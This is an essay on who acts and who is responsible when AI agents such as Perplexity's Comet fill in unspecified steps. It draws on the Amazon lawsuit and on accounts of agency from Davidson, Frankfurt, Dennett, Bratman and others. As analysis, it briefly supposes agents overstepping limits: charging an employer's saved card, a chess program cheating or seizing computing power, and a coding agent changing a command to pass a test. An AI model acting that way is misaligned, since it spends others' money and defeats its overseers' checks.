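# Who acts when an AI system fills in the steps nobody specified

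## When a person sets a goal and a machine chooses the steps

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment form, that takes several steps towards a goal. A person supplies the goal and the system works out most of the steps, which is the point of using one. As Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a driverless taxi would be of little use if the rider had to specify every action on the way. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers describe the steps nobody specified in different ways, and which description is right matters when one of those steps costs somebody money.

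Even a small purchase can raise the question of who is acting. Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can carry out tasks on websites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, gives the example of a shopper who has Comet look for the best price on a 24-pack of toilet paper, then tells it to place the order if the result looks good. In a simpler case, a user who has already logged in to Amazon types "Reorder toilet paper" and turns to something else.

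The user has stated a kind of product and an action. The word "reorder" also hints that a past purchase should serve as the pattern. The system still has to settle the following:

- Brand. The last two orders may have been for different ones, or the usual one may be out of stock.
- Quantity. The last order may have been a single pack, or six packs before a house full of guests.
- Price. The same pack may cost half as much again as it did in spring, and the user named no ceiling.
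- Seller and delivery. Other businesses also sell through Amazon's site, and under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) a customer who picks one of their offers buys from that business and not from Amazon.
- Permission. The shop may not allow assistants of this sort at all.

An instruction with gaps like these is underspecified. An unspecified step is one the system takes that the instruction neither stated nor ruled out. More careful wording removes some of the gaps, though fewer than one might expect. "Best price on a 24-pack" fixes the count and gives a criterion, but it leaves open whether the price is compared per pack or per sheet, whether it includes delivery, and whether the shop permits the assistant.

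### How the system works through a request

Comet looks like one thing and is really several. In a court brief supporting Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) described three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an Assistant that runs inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's own servers. Engineers call the software around a model its harness. The harness gives the model its context, runs the commands it produces and decides when to ask a person. In Comet the Assistant does roughly that job. For the toilet paper, the sequence goes something like this:

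1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with information about the page on the screen and any browsing history that seems relevant.
2. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format. Here the first tool call might be to open the page of past orders.
3. The harness passes the command to the browser, which requests the page from Amazon just as it would if the user had clicked the link.
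4. Amazon's server returns the page, and the harness sends what it shows back to the model.
5. The model produces the next command, and the loop repeats until the model returns a final message, the harness stops for a person's decision, or the user halts it.

The model only produces text. *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, by the ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, describes it as translating the request into a command that other systems execute. Perplexity's servers do not contact the shop either; Amazon's own expert witness conceded this, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The user's computer sends Amazon a request carrying the user's login cookie, the string by which a site recognises a returning customer. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, on the blog Educated Guesswork, explains that the cookie is needed because a browser that makes purchases for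 someone has to make them as that person. So the selection of a pack happens on a computer at Perplexity, and the click that buys it happens on the user's laptop, under the user's name. There are therefore at least two places where "the action" could be said to have happened.

A person can step in before the system starts if the harness displays a plan. They can also step in at a login page, just before payment, or at any moment with a stop button. Accounts of Comet differ on this. Perplexity's court brief, as reported by PPC Land, says the Assistant cannot log in to an Amazon account by itself and needs an extra manual authorisation from the user for purchases. Reviewers for the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of such products, saw no request for approval when they tested Comet, though they could watch a running list of its actions and stop it at any time. Both accounts could be right if the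 reviewers' tasks never reached a checkout or if Perplexity changed the product in between.

If the user has only a stop button and is away from the screen, the order goes through, whereas a harness that requires confirmation holds the order until the user approves it. Even a confirmation covers only what the screen displays. A user who approves one pack at a stated price has accepted the brand, the count and the cost, but has not seen the listings the system passed over, and the checkout page is unlikely to mention that the shop objects to the assistant.

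### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" means different things in computing, philosophy and law, and much confusion about the toilet paper comes from switching between these meanings without noticing.

In computing, the standard reference is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. It describes agents by what they do: they operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states that its account of AI agency, unlike many philosophical and legal ones, does not require mental states like those of human beings. Some definitions require very little. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that come in degrees (representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning,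 learning, and doing all this without outside control), and they call a robot vacuum cleaner an agent even though it has only a modest share of them. The definition in Amazon's conditions is broader still, covering any software that takes even "semi-autonomous action" on someone's instruction. Because the term is used so loosely, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes a narrower technical vocabulary, and deliberately does not try to redefine the philosophical notion of agency.

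That philosophical notion concerns the difference between acting and having something merely happen to you or through you. Someone who breaks a glass by throwing it acts, while someone who breaks it because their arm jerks during a seizure does not. Most accounts tie the difference to intentions or reasons, and many also link it to being answerable to others. Philosophers disagree about how much of this an agent needs, and therefore about whether any present AI system qualifies.

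In law, agency has another meaning, a relationship between two persons. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. One person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty. An estate agent with authority to sign for a client is a legal agent. A burglar who forces a window is acting in the philosopher's sense, but he is not anyone's legal agent.

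*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) distinguishes a legal agent, who extends the principal's legal personality, from a software agent, a tool that extends what a person can do. It warns that using the word "agent" for both hides this difference. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers in Montreal, calls the movement between technical and philosophical registers "conceptual slippage".

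Comet owes the user no duties, including a duty to find the best deal, even though it is called an agent. An agent in the legal sense owes its principal loyalty, but Comet is an agent only in the computing sense and has consented to nothing. Perplexity may owe the user something, but only under its contract with the user or consumer law. Desai and Riedl found that computer science's theory of agents lacks duties of loyalty, and they argue that developers should build something like those duties into the software. This would hardly be necessary if calling software an agent already created them.

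An argument can also shift from the computing sense of "agent" to the philosophical one. Perplexity's defenders would make this mistake if they argued that Comet is an agent, that agents answer for what they do, and that a bad order is therefore Comet's fault and not the company's. Comet is an agent in the computing sense, which also covers a vacuum cleaner, so calling it an agent doesn't excuse the company from blame.

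The opposite mistake is to conclude that the user did everything because Comet has no intentions and is therefore not an agent. A lack of intentions may mean that Comet is not an agent in the philosophical sense, but showing that Comet did not act does not show that the user did. The user may still have to pay, whoever acted, because under Amazon's conditions account holders accept responsibility for all activity under their accounts. The same clause would make them responsible for what a teenager did after finding the password.

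### Four separate questions

At the Montreal symposium the ethicist Dominic Martin recommended, in Facal's summary, that debates about AI start from the practical question at stake, such as responsibility or moral status, and not from whether a system is truly conscious. For unspecified steps there are at least four questions, and people often run them together:

1. Is the system an agent in the philosophical sense? Does it act at all?
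2. Whose action is the result? The purchase might be the user's, the system's, the company's, or in some way shared.
3. Who is responsible? This can mean who caused the result, who deserves blame for it, or who has a legal duty to pay.
4. Who deserves credit, if the result is good?

Suppose a user wanted one pack and ten arrive. The causes include the user's brief request, a confusing quantity box on the seller's page, the model's command, and a harness that doesn't check for unusual amounts. Blame is narrower than causation and depends on who could have foreseen and prevented the mistake. Those who might be to blame include the developer who built the product, the deployer who connected it to real systems and granted it access, and the user who made the request. With a consumer browser, the user is also partly a deployer, because they installed it and logged in. Someone who did nothing blameworthy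 can still be legally liable, as Amazon's account clause illustrates.

Answering one of the questions seldom settles the next. A human assistant who orders office supplies acts, but the purchase is the employer's. A manufacturer may have to pay for a car's defective brakes, even though the car does not act. The law can also separate the questions. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that, in Amazon's lawsuit over Comet, a US appeals court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, but left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds.

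People don't assign credit in quite the same way as blame. If the system finds an excellent pack at half the usual price, the user still owes the money for it, but few people would praise the user for shrewd shopping. Typing three words seems to be enough to make someone the buyer, but not enough to earn them credit for finding the bargain.

### Three kinds of unspecified step

Some unspecified steps deserve more worry than others. It helps to sort them by whether they fit what the user wanted and whether the user was entitled to ask for them.

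Most of the unspecified steps are routine means to the stated goal. To reorder a product, the system has to open the page of past orders, read it and click through to the product. The user mentioned none of this and would find it odd to be asked about it. Chai and Railton imagine an AI agent that is told to buy a cinema ticket and, without further prompting, looks up the films showing in town, reads reviews and takes account of the user's known tastes. Looking up the films is a routine means to buying the ticket.

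Picking the film, by contrast, is a choice between outcomes the user would care about, as is choosing the brand, price and delivery date of the toilet paper. Desai and Riedl give the example of a self-driving car calculating an efficient route, which has to trade speed against distance and tolls. The passenger would accept any of several routes but has a preference among them and could state it if asked.

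Whether a system makes such choices well depends on whose standard is used. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) objected that Comet may not select the best price or delivery method and does not give customers the option to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Educated Guesswork replies that Amazon's own pages steer shoppers towards sponsored products, and that an assistant can skip those and rank by what the user wants. Each side has a commercial or professional stake in its view, and neither measures how good the purchases are. Both assume that someone other than the user is arranging the options.

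The third kind of step crosses a limit the user never stated. Desai and Riedl, following Russell and Norvig, describe a chess program whose objective is to win. It plays chess if it is confined to the board, but if it can act beyond the board, it might distract its opponent, make illegal moves while the opponent looks away, or take extra computing power. All of these serve the objective as its programmer wrote it. Kolt raises similar questions about a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He asks whether the agent may use any platform and when it must come back to the user for consent.

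Some unstated limits belong to the user, such as a sum the user would never spend on toilet paper. Others belong to someone else, and the user cannot waive them by clicking "confirm". Amazon's conditions, for example, require any software agent to identify itself by name in every request and to stay away if Amazon has asked it to. Perplexity's Comet browser sends the same identifying label as Google's Chrome. Educated Guesswork points out that new browsers commonly imitate established ones because many sites withhold features from browsers they do not recognise. Whatever its motive, Perplexity set the label in advance, and the model did not choose it while looking for toilet paper. According to Perplexity's brief, as PPC Land reports it, Amazon has acknowledged that its conditions bind only its users, so the rule applies to the user, who did not set the label, and not to Perplexity.

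The boundaries between these kinds of step are not sharp, and they vary from person to person. Most buyers hardly need to be asked whether they want scented or unscented paper, but the choice can matter a great deal to someone with a skin allergy. Some users would also mind a good deal that opening the order history, an apparently routine step, may send information from that page to Perplexity's servers. A system given only the instruction "Reorder toilet paper" cannot always tell which kind of step it is about to take. How often AI agents in that position ask, guess or carry on is an empirical question.

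## Philosophical accounts of what makes a system an agent

Whether Comet does anything when it picks out a pack of toilet paper, or whether something merely happens on two computers, depends on what acting requires. Philosophers have proposed several conditions, and they don't agree. The differences are easiest to see on a few fixed cases:

- A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it.
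- A chess program of the older kind, which searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by rules its programmers wrote.
- A language model that receives one question and returns one answer.
- A coding agent (an AI agent that writes software) with an hour to fix a bug. It reads files, edits them, runs the project's tests and edits again when a test fails.

### Beliefs and desires as causes

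The traditional answer is that people act when their reasons move them to. Donald Davidson gave this view its modern form in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (usually a desire, but sometimes a sense of duty or a passing urge) and believes that this action is of that kind. The attitude and the belief together cause the action. Davidson requires causation because a person can have a good reason for doing something and yet do it for a different reason.

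One action can have many descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He did one thing, and his reason for doing it explains why he turned on the light but not why he alerted the prowler. So if a coding agent acts at all, and its repair also breaks a colleague's script, the agent broke the script, though not on purpose.

The standard objection to causal accounts is that beliefs and desires can cause the right movement in the wrong way. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the man to fall, but he doesn't let go on purpose. Davidson came to think that nobody could define the right kind of cause without using the notion of intention, and he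 conceded in the book's introduction that his request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing doubts about causal views in general, including about whether actions are events at all.

Davidson's view is hard to apply to machines because it is unclear which of their internal states, if any, are beliefs and desires. It is natural to say of a coding agent, "It edited the parser because it wanted the tests to pass and believed the parser was at fault." On Davidson's view, this is true only if the system has that desire and that belief, and they caused the edit.

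### Guiding what one does

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt defined action as behaviour that the agent guides while it is happening. He thought philosophers were wrong to define it by what came before the behaviour. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the controls for a minute, yet he is guiding the car because he is ready to brake or steer if it goes wrong.

Frankfurt's best-known argument against explaining action by intention concerns spiders. As *Mind and Reality*, a philosophy lecture course, presents it, there is a difference between what a spider does and what merely happens to it, and the same difference exists in human lives. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate, so intention can't explain the difference in spiders, and therefore it can't explain it in people either. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* cites research on spider cognition as a reason to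 doubt the premise that spiders have no intentions.

If agency is guided behaviour, a thermostat seems to qualify as an agent, because it corrects for an open window. Frankfurt's reply to such cases uses the pupils of the eye. Their widening in dim light serves a purpose and corrects itself, but a mechanism inside the person guides it, not the person. The guidance therefore has to belong to the agent, so the account relies on the notion it was supposed to explain. An AI system that spends an hour editing, testing and correcting is about as good an example of guided behaviour as any machine provides, but its guidance may still be like that of the pupils, which belongs to no agent.

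### Prediction from outside

To take Daniel Dennett's intentional stance towards something is to treat it as having beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what would be sensible given them. This approach avoids the search for inner states. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". For example, a chess player can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen without ever having seen its code. The stance also works for a thermostat, but it adds almost nothing to knowing about the switch.

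Many people object that Dennett's approach, which defines agency by successful prediction, makes agency depend on the observer. List suggests treating successful prediction as evidence of agency instead, in the way that a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. This answers the objection, but it means agency must be some further fact about the system, and Dennett's approach was attractive because it needed no further fact.

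### Behaviour at a chosen level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also do without minds, and they give three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system changes state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can change state without one.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

A system meets these conditions only at a given "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to track. Someone who watches a coding agent's edits sees it adapt when it picks up a project's odd way of naming files, but an engineer who watches the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, sees no change. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses this difference to argue against Floridi and Sanders, noting that a user may take a system for a moral agent when its designer can see that it runs on a table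 of rules it cannot modify.

Figà-Talamanca raises an objection in *From AI to Octopi and Back*. Three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. When the animal fetches food, the tentacle itself determines where to bend, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. The tentacle responds, acts without orders from the brain and adjusts its movements, so it meets all three criteria. But its actions make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing, and Figà-Talamanca concludes that the octopus is the agent. Floridi and Sanders could accept that the tentacle is also an agent, at a level of abstraction that leaves out the rest of the animal. But agents would then be very common, and users would learn little from being told that Comet is one.

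### Agency by degrees

Since each condition picks out something that matters, several philosophers have stopped looking for a single one. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), places systems on five scales:

- Goal-directedness. At the low end, a system reaches for certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance, as a bacterium does. At the high end, it represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and picks the action with the highest expected value.
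- Autonomy. A minimally autonomous system can start behaving without anyone setting it off. A highly autonomous one also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy, or direct impact on the world. A system has none if it only gives information to a person who then acts, and a little if it acts while a person supervises. High efficacy means acting successfully on the physical world with no help or monitoring.
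- Planning. The system has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they make possible later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- Intentionality, or acting for reasons. Dung holds that it is enough for a system to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether anything less would do.

A system gets a profile rather than a total score, so it may make no sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. A thermostat scores higher than a language model on efficacy because it heats the room, while the model only returns text. Dung cites ChatGPT as a system that does nothing until someone prompts it, which is still a fair description of a model answering one question. A coding agent also needs a prompt, but it then works for an hour and changes files directly. Its efficacy depends partly on the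 harness, because the same model scores lower if a person has to approve every edit.

Dung's scales largely leave out whether a system's goals fit together. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* (2026) that this coherence matters more as a system becomes more sophisticated. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' good opinion. If he weighs these aims differently from one minute to the next, his actions will keep undoing one another, however clever each choice is. Agents therefore need mechanisms that keep their aims reasonably consistent. Accounts that start from real internal representations have to add this requirement separately. Dennett's approach already includes it, because nobody can predict a system's behaviour from its goals if that behaviour has no stable pattern.

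A coding agent can go wrong in this way if it decides early on to leave the program's public commands unchanged, then renames one forty minutes later to make a test pass. A written plan that it rereads, or a test that fails when a command changes, would count as the sort of mechanism Shea has in mind.

The right number of scales is open to argument. Crook uses eight in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, including embodiment and two kinds of coherence. He rates a video recommender high on pursuing its goal, low to moderate on autonomy, and very low on having a body or reflecting on its aims.

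In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue for a threshold rather than a scale, because people rely on machines but trust agents, and need to know which they are dealing with. They count a system as an agent if its history, repertoire of behaviour and surroundings all shape what it does and which goals it forms, and if its actions in turn reshape them. Cats meet this standard, but single-celled organisms don't. The language models of 2024 didn't meet it either, though Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that adding a memory and tools might produce an agent. A coding agent that saves notes and consults them the next day is close to what they described.

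### The sceptics

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that large language models are not the kind of agent that can be morally responsible. On his view, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to a course of action and answer for it. To do so, it needs states that mean something to the agent itself and an ability to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet thinks the meaning of a model's output also depends on people in this way. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one, so a second run may give a different answer. Keshet argues that this randomness varies the result without making anyone its author. He applies the same argument to models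 that write out several lines of reasoning and select one, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score rather than by recognising a reason as a reason.

The claim in Keshet's title is right, but it supports less of the argument than one might think. Having the software always take the most probable token removes the randomness without changing the dispute about agency.

List replies most directly to the rest. A complete description of a voter's neurons wouldn't mention choosing either, yet nobody concludes that she didn't choose. List places agency at a higher level of description, where a system has goals and options and would have acted differently with different goals. If the best explanation of an AI system's behaviour has that form, then for List the system makes choices, whatever its underlying mechanism.

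Keshet anticipates this argument. He says that describing a system as having a belief can be useful even if the belief means nothing to the system, and that responsibility requires beliefs that do mean something to it. List's account doesn't show that a system's beliefs mean anything to it, because he deliberately defines free will in practical terms. List has a good case that token prediction doesn't rule out choosing, but Keshet can still deny that the system deserves blame for its choices.

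Keshet's description of how models learn is easier to challenge. He describes training as predicting the next token in existing text, with no sampling, which fits the first stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and its weights are adjusted according to a score for the outcome. Dung, following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, credits systems that learn this way with a minimal ability to plan, because they learn to take steps whose benefits come only later. Keshet also argues that a model's words have no contact with the things they stand for. But when a coding agent issues a command to delete a file, the file is deleted, and the next command that needs it fails. Keshet could answer that the model learns of this only through more tokens. That is true, but people also learn about the world only through nerve impulses.

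Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), grants that one can define agency so that software has it, but asks what anyone gains by doing so. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first the results surprise her, but with practice she learns which commands to give and what to expect, until she uses the robot as she would a brush. Visitors to the gallery insist that the robot did the work, and Holtgrave thinks they say so only because they lack her practical knowledge. Similarly, people who burn their hair on a toaster explain nothing by talking about the toaster's agency. The painter doesn't need to understand how the robot works, just as a photographer doesn't need to know the physics of a camera. Chance doesn't matter either, since someone who throws dice intends a random result.

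Dennett's chess example is evidence against this. The people who wrote a chess program know it better than anyone, and they too will say that it is going after the queen, because no other description is as quick or as useful. Holtgrave's own example is a bigger problem for him. He says that a labourer on a building site is both a tool and an agent, and that when the building fails nobody attributes the failure to the foreman's lack of practical knowledge. But a foreman may know a labourer so well that nothing the man does surprises him, and the labourer is still an agent. If knowledge removes the robot's agency but not the labourer's, some other difference between them must explain why. Holtgrave would presumably say that the labourer is an agent in a stronger sense. That may well be true, but explaining the stronger sense requires an account of agency, and he set that question aside.

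Still, he is right to demand that talk of agency improve the explanation. It hardly does so for a thermostat. With the coding agent, an experienced user may know that the bug will be fixed within an hour but have no idea which files will change. The painter who has mastered her robot knows both the result and the steps that lead to it.

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to describe agency as a status that people grant to one another and that makes no sense apart from accountability. They reject the assumption, shared by most of the other accounts, that agency is a property of an individual system. They suggest asking whether users would blame a system for a failure, accept its explanations as real answers, or expect it to return a gift. They expect these questions to sound absurd, and so find little agency in today's AI agents.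 They also think companies have a motive to claim otherwise, since convincing the public that a product acts by itself may shift some of the blame onto the product.

List's driving licence example also applies to Timaite and Castelle's view that agency is ascribed. They mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. A car drives just as well the day after it loses its permit, so driving involves an ability as well as a status. Their view also makes it hard to be wrong about agency. They accept that language models are agents only for the researchers who test them for deception, yet whether a coding agent reports or conceals a failed test doesn't depend on what any researcher ascribes to it. Their view is more convincing on accountability, because a court couldn't determine whom to hold liable from a profile on Dung's scales.

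### The accounts applied to the four systems

Few of these writers discuss all four systems, so most of the entries below apply their conditions to cases they didn't consider.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Model giving one answer | Coding agent for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No | Only if its scores count as desires and its searches as beliefs | Unclear what its reasons would be | Same doubt, though reasons would explain much more |
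| Frankfurt | Corrects itself, but so does a pupil | Responds to the opponent; unclear whose guidance it is | Little behaviour to guide | Strongest of the four; still unclear whose guidance it is |
| Dennett | Barely | Yes | Yes, to a modest extent | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders | No, its rules never change | No, unless it learns | No, it waits for a prompt | Yes to someone watching its edits, no to someone watching its weights |
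| Dung | A minimal goal and direct impact | A goal, but hardly any direct impact | A goal, but no autonomy or direct impact | Goals, planning and some direct impact; reasons uncertain |
| Shea | One aim, so nothing to reconcile | One aim, so nothing to reconcile | Too brief for its aims to clash | Needs ways to keep its aims consistent, and may have some |
| Keshet | No | No | No | No |
| Holtgrave | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool, for someone who knows how to use it |
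| Timaite and Castelle | Not unless people hold it to account | Same | Same | Same |

The last two columns may describe the same model. One set of weights can both answer a single question and run a coding job, and several of the accounts treat these two cases differently. On those accounts, whether a system is an agent depends on more than its weights.

### Which thing would be the agent

The term "coding agent" could refer to at least four things. One is the trained model, a large file of numbers that a developer may be running for thousands of users at once. Another is a single running copy of the model, working on one task. A third is the character that the copy presents, such as a careful, apologetic engineer. The fourth is the model and harness together, including the tools, saved notes and rules about when to stop and ask.

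The trained model is a poor candidate for the agent because at any moment it may be helping one customer write advertisements and another block them, so it fails Shea's requirement badly. The computer it runs on is no better a candidate. List points out that people attribute choices to a person, not to her brain, and he would likewise attribute an AI system's choices to the whole choice-making system that the hardware and software produce.

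In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers also favours identifying what we talk to with something that lasts as long as the conversation, rather than with the weights or the hardware, because one conversation can move between machines. This account fits a chatbot better than an hour of coding. During a coding job, the harness may start extra copies to help, or clear the model's working context and restart it from a summary, so a copy can end before the job does.

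Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it and, when the player gives up, names something that fits. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never settled on one. The character it played had an object in mind, but nothing in the model corresponded to that object. This is a reason to doubt that what a system says about itself reveals beliefs and desires of the kind Davidson describes. The character is still a poor candidate for the agent. If an actor playing a thief walks off with a real wallet, it is the actor who has taken it. Shanahan and colleagues make the related point that a system that only plays a part can still do real harm.

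The model and harness together look like the best candidate for the agent behind steps that nobody specified. The harness runs the model's commands and gives the model the test results that let the system correct its course and the notes that keep its aims consistent. Figà-Talamanca's point about the tentacle also favours the larger unit, although he would include the user as well. Comet would then be one system, and it would no longer matter much whether "the action" happened on Perplexity's computer or the user's.

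The drawback is that such an agent has rather arbitrary boundaries. One company may supply the model, another the harness, and the user the permissions, and changing the settings can create a different agent. Whether the agent's steps also belong to the user is a further question.

### What argument can settle

Conceptual argument is good at blocking bad inferences. A system that "only predicts tokens" could still be an agent, and a system that is an agent by Dennett's standard, or by Floridi and Sanders's, doesn't necessarily deserve blame. Conceptual argument can also show that two people who seem to disagree about a machine are really disagreeing about a word, as Keshet and List partly are about free will.

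A philosophical account of agency can't establish what is inside a particular coding agent. List cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who think that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, and he describes experiments that found individual units in these models that track places and dates. Goals are harder to find. List's idea of control suggests changing the goal that the system appears to have, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether its steps change too. Some mathematical definitions of agency start from a similar idea. Such an experiment wouldn't answer Keshet, because he doesn't say what result would show that a goal means something to the system that has it.

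## Philosophical accounts of whose action it is

Philosophers who disagree about whether Comet acts can still agree that the user does, because what a person does often takes in the work of other people, animals and machines. How much it takes in may depend on the step. After a user types "Reorder toilet paper", suppose Comet does three things the user never mentioned:

- It opens the page of past orders, a routine means to the goal.
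- It finds the usual brand out of stock and picks another, a choice the user would care about.
- It finds that the user's card has expired and pays with their employer's card, which the browser saved during a work trip. This crosses a limit the user never stated.

### How far an action stretches

When Davidson's man flips the switch, he also lights the room and alerts the prowler. The philosopher Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, because a speaker can squeeze the description of an action down to a finger movement or pull it out to include the consequences. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) gives Feinberg's example: Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter's opening the door caused Paul's death, or that Peter killed Paul. In Davidson's version of the rule, people cause whatever their actions cause.

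The rule requires an intention only at the start. Davidson imagined a naval officer who presses a button to summon a steward with tea. The button instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, so the officer has sunk the ship. If a wave had knocked him against the button, he would not count as the agent, although the ship would still have sunk. The user of Comet meant to type the three words. On Davidson's rule, the user opened the order page, bought the other brand and charged the employer's card, though the charge, like the sinking, was unintentional.

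Davidson also held that an action ends when the person's bodily movement ends, even if its effects come later. A queen who pours poison into the king's ear has nothing left to do once her hand has moved, though the poison has yet to kill him. By the same reasoning, the user finished buying toilet paper on pressing Enter, before Comet had looked at any listings. That sounds odd, but it explains how the purchase can be the user's even though the user didn't choose the brand, since Comet's steps are consequences of what the user did.

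Some verbs don't apply to what a person does through someone else. Fockner notes that causing someone to move his finger is different from moving his finger. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, observes that you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. "Buy" does apply, since people often buy houses through solicitors, but "choose" does not. So the user bought the other brand but did not choose it.

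### When someone else steps in

Davidson considered a harder case, in which Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford. Jones has not shot Clifford, but Davidson left open whether Jones has killed him. According to Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offered a general rule for such cases, that a third party's "free, voluntary and informed act" breaks the chain of causation. The rule seems to match how people ordinarily think. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology and finds good support for Hart and Honoré's two main principles, choice and abnormality.

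The rule creates a dilemma for unspecified steps. If Comet is an agent, its choice of brand may break the chain between the user and the purchase, which would make it hard to see how the user bought anything. If Comet is a tool, the chain is unbroken, and buying the other brand is the user's action even though nobody chose that brand.

I think both halves of the dilemma are weaker than they look.

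An agent's intervening act breaks the chain only if it is free, voluntary and informed. A dog sent to fetch the newspaper may bring back the neighbour's. Most accounts would count the dog as an agent of some kind, yet nobody would say that the owner had no part in taking the paper. Comet may meet Dennett's standard for agency while its act falls well short of being free, voluntary and informed, especially if nothing it received showed whose card it was using. On the tool view, the user did something that nobody chose, which is not strange, since the naval officer did the same. The view doesn't require the strange claim that the user *intentionally* bought the other brand.

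The principle of abnormality may matter more for the employer's card. Hart and Honoré called a dropped match the cause of a fire, and the oxygen a mere condition, because the match is the abnormal element. If assistants almost never switch to another person's card, the switch looks like the cause and the user's three words like a mere condition. If assistants often switch cards and users know it, typing those words looks more like the cause.

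The rule about free acts also fits interference by outsiders better than it fits delegated work. When an employee orders stationery for her company, her act is free, voluntary and informed, but the company has still bought the stationery. So the purchase must be the company's for some reason other than an unbroken causal chain.

### Filling in someone else's plan

One possible answer is that the employee is carrying out the company's plan. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, argues that plans are normally partial. A woman decides in March to visit her sister in July without deciding how to travel. Her decision settles the end, and she must later work out the means. It also rules out options that clash with it, such as a work trip in the same week. When she books a train in June, the booking is part of the plan she made in March.

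"Reorder toilet paper" is a partial plan too, but the user leaves the rest to Comet. On Bratman's view, the missing steps must both reach the goal and fit the planner's other plans, and Comet has little information about those. The user may be moving house on Friday, saving for the rent, or boycotting a particular manufacturer. A person filling in her own plan would take such things into account, often without noticing. Comet can choose an effective means to the stated end that the user would have rejected at once.

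Filling in a plan doesn't by itself make a system a planner. A satnav fills in the route when someone plans to drive to Leeds, but it is natural to call it a mechanism. Bratman's planners also stick with their intentions for a while, use them to limit what they consider next, and revise the remaining steps when an early one fails. A coding agent that keeps a task list for an hour and reworks it after a failed test does something similar. Comet does less of this when it reorders toilet paper. But even the coding agent is working towards a goal someone else set, and planning skill alone doesn't give it the standing to act in that person's name. If a skilled travel planner books your holiday without being asked, for example, that doesn't make you the buyer.

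### Proxies and surrogates

In Ludwig's account of proxy agency, what one person does counts as another person's doing something. If you give a friend power of attorney to complete the sale of your house, she signs the papers and you sell the house. According to Ludwig, this works because you have authorised her, the other side accepts the arrangement, and she has taken on the role. A court-appointed guardian who sells a child's shares acts in the child's name, but the child hasn't authorised anyone, so we don't say that the child sold them.

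Proxies often have some freedom. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig contrasts a spokesperson who repeats a prepared statement with one who answers questions in her own words. He also considers an investor who lets someone else manage his money. The investor counts as buying and selling shares, and he is intentionally handling his investments, but he doesn't intentionally buy the particular shares his proxy picks. By the same reasoning, the user who got the other brand of toilet paper did buy that brand, and intentionally bought toilet paper, but didn't intentionally buy that brand.

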